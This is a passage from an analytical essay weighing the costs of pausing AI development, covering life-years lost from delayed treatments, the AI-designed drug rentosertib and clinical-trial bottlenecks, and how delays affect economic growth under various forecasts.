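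If the treatment is delayed by one year, a year's worth of people would die without it. But the total number of deaths up to some distant date would be about the same with or without the delay, because the people whom a prompt treatment saved would also have died by then. So *d* × *A* is best read as the number of people who miss the treatment. Together they lose *d* × *A* × *L* years of life, where *L* is the average number of years the treatment would have added for each person.

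The size of *L* matters at least as much as the size of *A*. Here is what a one-year delay costs if 7 million people miss out:

| What the treatment would have done | Years lost per person | Total life-years lost | Shared among everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured one disease in an old person who soon dies of another | 5 | 35 million | a day and a half each |
| Delayed ageing by 20 years | 20 | 140 million | 6 days each |
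| Given them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good | 1,400 | 10 billion | 14 months each |

The last row uses Bostrom's assumption about success. A treatment that powerful would presumably save more than 7 million people a year, so the true figure under that assumption would be higher. Two people could agree on the number of deaths and still give estimates of the loss that differ almost 300-fold.

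Barnett compares the 680 million deaths during a ten-year pause with the combined death toll of the two world wars, the Mongol conquests and several other wars. Barnett recognises that most people who die during a pause will be old, and that the comparison holds only if AI would have greatly extended their lives. A young soldier killed in 1916 lost perhaps 50 years of life. If AI would only have cured the disease that killed them, most people who die during a pause would lose far less than that.

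Counting years of life lost instead of deaths also changes which treatments look most valuable. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) calculates years of life lost by multiplying the deaths at each age by a standard remaining life expectancy for that age. A death in infancy counts for more than 80 years and a death at 85 for fewer than ten. A vaccine that saves 100,000 babies therefore saves at least eight times as many years as a heart drug that saves 100,000 people aged 85. If the drug also restored its patients to the health of 20-year-olds, it would save nearly as many years as the vaccine.

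People are dying at later ages. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at 80 or older, up from 17% in 1995. As this happens, an ordinary cure will tend to add fewer years of life for each death it prevents, while a treatment for ageing itself could help more people.

The two ways of counting can give opposite answers about which part of the world loses more. INED gives Europe 11.4 deaths a year per thousand people and Africa only 7.5, although life expectancy is 79.6 years in Europe and 64.4 in Africa. As Our World in Data explains, an older population has a higher crude death rate even when people are no more likely to die at any given age. Counting deaths relative to population therefore makes Europe look worse off than Africa.

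## From an AI discovery to a treated patient

A new drug usually takes more than a decade to get from a first idea to a pharmacy. Researchers first look for a target, most often a protein that helps drive the disease, then design a molecule that acts on it. They test the best candidate in cells and animals. In Phase 1, they give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to check that it is safe and find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in patients. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough patients to satisfy a regulator. After approval, a company still has to make the drug in quantity, and patients, insurers or governments have to pay for it.

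Most drugs that enter trials are never approved. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry group, found that between 2011 and 2020, 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 29% of those passed Phase 2, and 58% of the drugs that remained passed Phase 3. Regulators then approved 91% of the drugs that companies submitted. Together, these rates give a drug entering trials about an 8% chance of approval. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) puts it at about 10%. Drugs fail most often in Phase 2 because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps sick people.

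### Rentosertib, from 2019 to 2030

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the furthest along of the drugs for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people in which the lungs gradually scar and stiffen. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two main existing drugs slow the decline but do not reverse it.

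| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 2.5–4 years | | End of 2019 to mid-2021 |
| Animal tests and preparation for trials | 1–2 years | | About a year |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) |
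| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% | March to September 2030 (hoped for) |

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the first steps. Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. It ranked TNIK highest within one family of proteins. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK, but nobody had tried it as a target for this disease. A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made the most promising ones, but the early versions dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tissue, so the team had to improve them. Getting from target to candidate took about 18 months. The candidate reduced scarring in mice and rats, and 78 healthy people took part in one of the Phase 1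 trials.

The Phase 2 trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, each for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. According to *AI Meets IPF* (2025), an account from Insilico, forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). It fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among the 17 patients on placebo (interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6).

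This evidence is encouraging but weak. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, plus or minus 130, so chance could account for all of it. The trial was mainly meant to test safety. Serious side effects were about as rare with the drug as with the placebo, but some patients stopped treatment, most often because of liver problems or diarrhoea, as Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

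Insilico then decided to skip the larger Phase 2 trial that often comes next and go straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Even so, two years passed between the last patient's final visit in the Chinese Phase 2 trial and the first dose in Phase 3. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that first dose on 9 September, and the trial's lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives a similar schedule from the company, which expects to enrol the last of 320 patients in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but finding the patients will take more than two years.

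So if all goes well, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years from target to approval. Insilico Medicine (2026) says reaching a candidate traditionally takes two and a half to four years, so AI saved perhaps one to two and a half years, all near the beginning. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that AI helps a great deal up to the candidate stage, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Even if the software had found the target and the molecule in an afternoon, and everything else had taken just as long, approval would not come until about March 2029.

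Someone diagnosed with the disease on the day of the first Phase 3 dose has at best an even chance of living until September 2030. The trial may also fail, as about four in ten Phase 3 trials do.

AI might also save time by choosing drugs that fail less often, since every failure sets researchers back several years. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, of which 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four succeeded, which is slightly better than average but could easily be luck. Perhaps AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but not yet much better at working out what causes disease. Insilico has 31 candidates and permission to test 13 of them in people, so there should be better evidence in a few years.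 But when *AI Meets IPF* appeared in 2025, no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through every phase of trials.

### A century of biology in a decade

Rentosertib came from specialised software used by human scientists. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines a far more capable AI system, running as millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and directing experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants. Amodei predicts that they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the first 5 to 10 years after such AI exists.

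He does not think that intelligence alone can do everything. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring pilots, and Amodei asks what would run short in the same way once intelligence became abundant. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and more intelligence might not help much.
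- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb forecaster could see only slightly further ahead than people do now.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **The laws of physics.** No amount of cleverness gets around these.

He expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

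Amodei bases his case for speed on how biology has advanced so far. He thinks more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. Amodei guesses that enough talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because too many experiments would have to work first time.

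Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow in large part because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge trial to show that it does more good than harm. Much better drugs would need much smaller trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If testing a drug took about a year, and researchers needed only a few attempts for each disease, a decade would be long enough to transform medicine.

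*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the prediction of a century's progress in a decade and adds two qualifications. Powerful AI might be only a year or two away, but many of its effects on society, good and bad, could take a few years longer. Very fast progress in biology could also go badly wrong; for example, attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them less stable or more power-seeking.

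Amodei's figures are guesses, as he says, and most of the rest depends on his guess of a tenfold increase in discoveries. But long trials would not refute him. Piper's example was a cure for cancer that someone expected in 2200. If AI able to find it arrived in 2035, and testing and manufacturing took five years, patients would have the cure in 2040, 160 years early.

### Trials that have to wait for people to get sick

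Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials cheaper and faster, thinks Amodei has confused how likely a drug is to pass a trial with how long the trial takes. However good a drug is, sites still have to recruit patients, ship the drug and satisfy regulators. Investigators also have to wait for the patients' outcomes.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, because rats lose bone after their ovaries are removed much as women do after menopause. Osteoporosis drugs pass Phase 3 about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for drugs in general. Reliable predictions have not been enough to bring new treatments quickly, however. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, and companies have largely stopped trying to develop more because the trials are so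 expensive. Even women at high risk do not break bones very often, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

Teslo expects ageing to be the extreme case, because showing that a treatment extends life or health could mean following large numbers of people for decades. If AI improved drugs but trials stayed as slow as they are now, investors would favour diseases where trials give quick results, such as some cancers, and ageing research would fall further behind.

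How long a trial of an ageing drug must last depends heavily on what the drug does. Suppose 1,000 people aged 80 take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo. In a rich country, roughly 50 of those on placebo would die in the first year. If the drug gave people the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, only about one of those taking it would die. A year would then be enough to show that the drug works, so Amodei's point about strong drugs holds in this case.

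Suppose instead that the drug halves the speed of ageing from the day people start taking it. After a year they would be biologically half a year younger than they would otherwise have been. The risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, so this trial might record 49 deaths against 50, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten years the yearly risk would be about a third lower, and the benefit would be clear. Teslo's estimate of decades therefore seems about right for a drug that gently slows ageing, especially if people start taking it in middle age, but much too long for one that reverses it. Even if a drug reversed ageing, a healthy 50-year-old would have reason to wait until its long-term safety was better known, because a one-year trial can't rule out harms that take longer to appear.

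Better surrogate endpoints could make the slower trials much shorter. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as bone density or tumour size, that reliably predicts what patients care about, such as fractures or death. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that regulators accepted quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. As a result, companies put more than twice as much research money into blood cancers. The study also estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises investment by 7 to 23%.

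For ageing, the leading candidates are "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from blood proteins, chemical marks on DNA or other measurements. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine's Chinese-language release *英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* (2026) announced that six such clocks all showed a lower biological age in patients who had taken rentosertib. If regulators trusted these clocks, a trial of an ageing drug might take months. Regulators have little reason to trust them yet, because nobody has shown that lowering a clock's reading with a drug makes people live longer. Showing this would take years of observation, at least for the first few drugs.

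AI could help find better predictors, but getting a regulator to accept one is slow for other reasons. Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo attributes the delay to factors other than the science: different companies held the data, nobody had much incentive to pay for something all their competitors could then use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque.

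Changing the rules for early trials might save time sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, researchers usually need to go through both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. People in the industry told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. Insilico ran some of rentosertib's first human studies in Australia and New Zealand. Early trials also matter because AI systems need data from human patients to predict which drugs will work, and much of that data can come only from trials.

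### From approval to worldwide use

Approval in one country leaves most of the world's patients untreated. More than three million people have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and a successful trial in China would not by itself make rentosertib available in Brazil or Nigeria. Even where doctors can prescribe it, insurers may hesitate to cover it. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that the two older drugs have unpleasant side effects and limited benefits, but will be hard to displace because they are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper.

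Amodei is more optimistic about this stage than about trials. He thinks medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used. That is often true over several decades, but very large numbers of people can die in the meantime.

From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable disease in rich countries. They initially cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, but in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350. The World Health Organization estimated that at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, roughly 2% of those who needed them. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki's government questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and resisted providing treatment. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008)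 compared the country's programme with what it could feasibly have provided, using Botswana and Namibia as guides, and concluded that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because treatment came too late. Around 30 million people worldwide now take antiretroviral drugs, so Amodei could fairly count them as a success, but the drugs already existed when those South Africans died.

A cure for hepatitis C has had a similar history. Pills that clear the virus in most patients within about three months went on sale in 2013 and 2014. One of the first, Sovaldi, had a list price of $84,000 for a 12-week course in the United States. The World Health Organization estimates that by the end of 2022 only about one in five infected people had received such pills, and that about 240,000 people died of the disease that year. Many infected people had never been tested and did not know they were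 ill, so an even better pill designed by an AI would do little for them.

### When a bottleneck passes on a delay and when it absorbs one

Even though trials and delivery take a long time, slowing AI by a year would still matter to patients whenever those steps cannot begin until AI has made its discovery.

Suppose AI designs a drug in 2030 and trials and approval take five years, so patients get it in 2035. If AI arrives a year later, it designs the drug in 2031 and patients get it in 2036. They would lose the same year whether the trials took one year or twenty, because the delay pushes back the whole sequence. This applies to Phase 3 trials of a new drug and to a regulator's review of the results, since neither can start until the drug exists.

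A bottleneck that will clear on the same date whenever AI arrives can have the opposite effect. Suppose that this drug treats ageing and only specialised clinics can give it, and that governments are already building the clinics for other reasons and will finish in 2038. If the drug passes its trials in 2035, patients wait three years for the clinics. If AI arrives a year later, the drug passes in 2036, but patients still get it in 2038. If AI arrives five years later, the drug passes in 2040, and patients get it two years later than they would have without the delay.

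In general, if a drug would be ready *s* years before the hospitals or factories it needs, delaying the drug by *d* years doesn't delay treatment if *d* is at most *s*, and delays it by *d* − *s* years if *d* is greater. The delay in treatment is the one to multiply by *A* when counting deaths.

When trial capacity is limited, a delay in discovering drugs often still delays treatment, but by less. Suppose AI designs 1,000 promising drugs at the start of 2030. Trial sites can test 100 of them that year, 200 the next, 300 the year after and so on, because their capacity is growing for reasons unrelated to AI. They finish testing at the end of 2033. If the designs arrive a year late, the sites can test 200 in 2031, and they finish in the spring of 2034. The first drug comes a year late, but the last comes only about ten weeks late. If capacity stayed at 100 a year, all 1,000 drugs would be a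 year late.

So it matters a great deal which bottlenecks would ease regardless of AI progress, and this is often hard to tell. Companies seldom build a factory for a drug that nobody has invented, so a delay in inventing an AI-designed treatment would mostly delay its factories too. General capacity, such as trained nurses, refrigerated transport, trial networks and working health systems, grows whether or not AI advances. The slow spread of HIV treatment in Africa had causes of both kinds. International funding and lower prices came largely because activists and governments responded to drugs that already existed, while clinics and roads were developing at their own pace.

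The lack of a whole industry can also be a bottleneck. Matthew Barnett gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses powerful magnets that hospitals usually cool with liquid helium. He argues that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because nobody could yet liquefy helium on a large scale and medical research alone would not have created that industry. He concludes that AI that is good only at medicine could not cure cancer or reverse ageing by itself, and that medicine needs AI that can speed up the rest of the economy too.

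If Barnett is right, his example complicates the argument for both sides. If supporting industries grow at their own pace, treatments would have to wait for them anyway, so slowing AI would delay treatments by less than it delays AI. But if general-purpose AI would have built those industries much faster, slowing AI would hold them back too. The second possibility seems more likely the more one expects of AI. Someone who agrees with Amodei that AI would gradually find ways around most bottlenecks should expect a year's delay in AI to delay treatments by close to a year. By contrast, there is more reason to think supporting industries would not be ready for the new drugs anyway if one expects AI to design excellent drugs and change little else.

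Working on a bottleneck while AI is delayed can also reduce how much the delay holds up treatments. Suppose that regulators will accept an ageing clock as an endpoint in 2038 whatever happens to AI, and that trials will then take two years instead of fifteen. A drug that AI designs in 2032 and one it designs in 2035 would both finish their trials in 2040. For regulators to accept the clock by 2038, somebody has to start collecting the evidence now, because the bone-density effort took 12 years.

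## Whether delayed economic growth is ever made up

Even after it arrives, a delayed economic boom can leave incomes lower than they would otherwise have been, because each year's growth builds on the income of the year before. This differs from a delayed medical treatment, which works as well five years late as it would have on time.

Suppose AI raises the growth rate of income from *g₀* to *g₁*, and slowing AI brings this change *d* years late. During those years the economy grows at *g₀* instead of *g₁*. After that it grows as fast as it would have done without the delay, but from a lower starting point. At every later date, its income equals what it would have been multiplied by

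exp(−(*g₁* − *g₀*) × *d*)

If growth rises from 2% to 10% a year and the delay is five years, the exponent is −0.08 × 5 = −0.4. Since exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, income is 33% lower.

| Years from now | Income if the boom starts now | Income if it starts in year 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 5 | 165 | 111 | 33% |
| 10 | 272 | 182 | 33% |
| 20 | 739 | 495 | 33% |
| 24 | 1,102 | 739 | 33% |

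In year 20, the late economy has an income of 495, a third less than the other economy's 739. It reaches 739 in year 24, four years later than the other economy. These are two measures of the same gap, because an economy growing at 10% a year takes four years to get from 495 to 739.

The lag is four years rather than five because the economy kept growing during the delay, and five years at 2% produced as much growth as one year of the boom. Ord, by contrast, assumed that humanity makes no progress during a delay. In general, the lag is (1 − *g₀*/*g₁*) × *d*, where *g₀* is the growth rate without AI, *g₁* is the growth rate with it, and *d* is the length of the delay. The lag is shorter than the delay as long as there is some growth without AI.

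At a discount rate of 3%, a fixed stream of gains, such as $1,000 a year forever, loses about 14% of its present value if it starts five years late, because exp(−0.03 × 5) is about 0.86. This is less than 33% because the gains do not grow. If income grows faster than the discount rate, distant years dominate the total, and the loss in present value approaches 33%. The 14% also assumes that the recipients are sure to live long enough to get the gains.

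### When the gap closes and when it widens

The gap at any date depends on how much extra growth the punctual economy has had over the previous *d* years. It stays the same if AI adds the same amount to growth every year, and the late economy catches up if the extra growth stops.

Suppose AI can make people at most four times as rich as they would have been without it. With the same growth rates as before, the punctual economy reaches this ceiling in year 17 and the late one in year 22. The gap is 33% until year 17 and then shrinks to nothing. Income statistics for year 30 would show no sign of the delay, but people do not get back the income they missed. Over the 22 years, the lost income adds up to about 15 years' worth of what they would have earned without AI. This is the same calculation as for deaths, *d* × *A*, with a five-year delay multiplied by a full annual gain of three times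 the income they would have had without AI.

A ceiling could arise if some work stays hard to automate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a set of interdependent tasks. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links", because a shortage of any one limits total output. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold on their preferred assumptions. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining work.

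If AI keeps raising the growth rate, the income gap caused by a delay widens over time. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the growth rate every year, so that growth is 3% after one year, 12% after ten and 32% after thirty. A five-year delay then leaves income 31% lower in year 10, 58% lower in year 20 and 75% lower in year 30, even though the delayed economy is never more than five years behind.

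In the most explosive version of Jones and Tonetti's model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. A five-year delay would move that date to shortly before 2065. In the last years before the original date, the gap between income with and without the delay would approach 100% of income without it. Income cannot actually become infinite, so something would have to stop the growth, and the delayed economy might then catch up.

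We may not be able to tell from early growth figures which case applies. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, they get almost the same growth for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. Growth then explodes if machines do every task and fades if they don't.

### Whether AI would catch up after a pause

The gap could also close if AI itself caught up. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple possibilities. Progress might resume at its old rate, leaving AI permanently a year behind after a year's pause. Or laboratories might catch up to the underlying trend, because the things they need kept improving during the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between.

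Chips and algorithms are the main things that could keep improving during a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing. Over five years, better chips alone would let the same training budget buy 3.7 times as much computing. If algorithms also kept improving at full speed, the budget would go about 900 times as far.

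The larger figure may be far too optimistic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on experiments, which need a lot of computing power. If that is right, a pause that stopped large experiments would also stop most new ideas. The assumption is partly a simplification, and it would be wrong if clever thinking mattered more than experiments.

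For shorter pauses, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a way to calculate how much of the lost time a laboratory could make up. In its main scenario, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a year's pause the laboratory has four times as much, so it could follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still used half, it would go faster. If four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, a rough calculation from the paper's equations shows that a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month programme would delay the programme's end by only about five months, though the first results would still come a year late.

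Such catch-up has little historical precedent. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for a technology that returned to its old trend after an outside event interrupted it, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of World War II. It rose very fast between 1963 and 1965, once drivers could put jet engines in cars, but did not quite reach the old trend.

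AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up after a delay is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the rules afterwards were stricter than before the pause. Investors and students also move to other fields. Inputs may improve more slowly when a big customer disappears. AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips that AI needs, whereas jet engines improved because of aircraft, regardless of what happened to racing cars.

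These reasons apply much more to a ban of several years than to a pause of a few months. In six months, few researchers would change careers, and builders would probably finish the data centres they had already started. So a short pause may well delay AI by less than the pause's own length, though a long one could delay it by more than that.

### What happened to economies that lost output

Countries have often fallen behind their expected growth for reasons other than a delayed technology, and some caught up quickly. By the end of the Second World War, Japan's output per person had fallen to about half its earlier peak. It regained that peak by the mid-1950s and then grew about 8% a year until the early 1970s, which took it far above its pre-war trend. In West Germany, income per person roughly doubled during the 1950s. Bombing had destroyed factories and homes in both countries, but many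 of the people who could rebuild them and run the factories had survived. Japanese and German companies could also copy the methods that American companies had kept improving.

Recoveries like these are unusual. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied a large set of rich and poor countries and found that most of the output lost in financial crises, and in some kinds of political crisis, is never regained. Output rebounded partly after civil wars, but not significantly after financial crises. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, report a lasting loss of about 5% after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and about 10% after a banking crisis. Using data up to 2012, they concluded that ordinary recessions also cause permanent losses. An earlier version of *Growth Dynamics* (Saxena and Cerra, 2005)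 found that poorer countries gain on richer ones during expansions, but that wars and crises set them back again.

Recoveries vary widely around the average. Sweden after its 1991 crisis and South Korea after its 1997 crisis returned to their old growth rates but did not make up the lost output, which is a level loss. Turkey eventually returned to its trend from before its 2000 crisis. Mexico recovered quickly after 1994 and exceeded its old trend.

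Some of the losses may also be smaller than they look, because researchers measure them against a guess about what output would have been otherwise. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence that people expect too much growth just before financial crises. If a boom could not have lasted, some of the output counted as lost would not have been produced even without the crisis.

A banking crisis bankrupts companies and leaves people unemployed for years. Slower AI would not do that, so we can't use the size of these losses to estimate the losses from a delay. The studies are more useful for judging whether some general force pulls economies back to the path they would have followed, and on average there does not seem to be one. Catching up is easier when there are more advanced countries to copy. If only one country slowed AI, it might later adopt what others had developed, as Japan did, and lose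 little in the long run. That would not be possible if the whole world slowed down.

### How much growth AI might bring

AI has done little for overall productivity so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably comes from causes older than generative AI, and that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

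Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ greatly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several of them into yearly rates. The lowest, based on economist Daron Acemoglu's work, is an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula and get a much larger effect on productivity. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the difference to the different inputs they used.

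Most economists expect fairly small effects even from very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the economists predicted American growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050 if AI outdoes humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

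Charles Jones's work explains why an economist might give such an answer. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer. Even then, if growth without AI would fall to 1%, a five-year delay would leave income about 5% lower.

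Weak links are the other part of the explanation. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy. Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. They prefer a σ of 0.3. If AI did half of all the work people are now paid for, or about a third of the economy, at infinite speed and no cost, output would then rise by less than 20%. With a σ of 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and at 1 or above the weak links disappear.

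Jones and Tonetti also simulate gradual automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Both simulations rely on a history of which tasks machines took over in each period, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this measurement "heroic".

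Critics think economists take weak links too seriously. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weak-links assumption. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation sooner than Jones does, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model a wide range of outcomes without estimating how likely each is. American economic growth in 2030 is 2.4% in their modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030. Anthropic published the model, which leaves out advanced robots. Anthropic reports in *What will our economic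 future look like?* that some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing very rapidly but consider 4–5% economic growth a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They advise people to think first about income levels. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while multiplying it by ten takes 16.6%. They think double-digit growth would require several unlikely things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy. People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce instead of shifting their money to things that still need human work. They quote Amodei as saying that growth could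 reach 10–15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as expecting 30% or more.

The table applies the level-loss formula to these rates, assuming growth of 2% without AI.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth with AI | Income lost after a one-year delay | Income lost after a five-year delay | Lag after a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 2.12% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3 months |
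| AI continues past automation (2075) | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1 year |
| Economists, if AI outdoes humans at most tasks (2050) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 7% | 2.1 years |
| Substantial scenario (2030) | 5.4% | 3% | 16% | 3.1 years |
| Extreme scenario (2030) | 15.4% | 13% | 49% | 4.4 years |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 30% | 24% | 75% | 4.7 years |

The formula assumes that growth jumps to the new rate at once and stays there, so it overstates the losses in the high-growth rows for the first few years. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% only at the end, and income in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Losing AI's entire contribution would therefore leave Americans 24% poorer in 2030, not 49% poorer as the formula implies.

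Unlikely forecasts can account for most of the expected loss of income from a delay. Someone who gives 30% growth a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects 2.5%, should expect a five-year delay to lower income by about 10% on average. More than three quarters of that loss comes from the 30% growth case.

The forecasts with the most growth tend to assume the most capable AI, which may also be the most dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay large gains until machines can do nearly everything, but breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage much sooner. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone. On his view, a delay would cost very little income, because AI would never have brought an economic boom.

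### Richer descendants, and people who die waiting

In the example with 10% growth, without the delay a person in year 30 would be 20 times as rich as people are today, and with it she would be 13 times as rich. Without any AI boom she would be less than twice as rich. How much the loss from delay matters depends on risk aversion, which also drives Jones's estimates of how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. If a given percentage cut in income hurts everyone equally, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to her, and the loss matters as much in year 30 as it would today. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster than that, the loss matters less. On one common assumption, doubling her income makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to her, and losing a third of her income hurts someone 20 times as rich as people today a twentieth as much as it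 would hurt a person today.

The same delay may be much worse for a poor person who is already old. According to the World Bank, about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Suppose that one of them is a 65-year-old woman who will die in eight years, and that her income grows at the same rate as everyone else's. A five-year delay would cost her about a quarter of the income she would otherwise have received in the rest of her life, or roughly three years of her present income, and economic growth after her death would not make up that loss to her.

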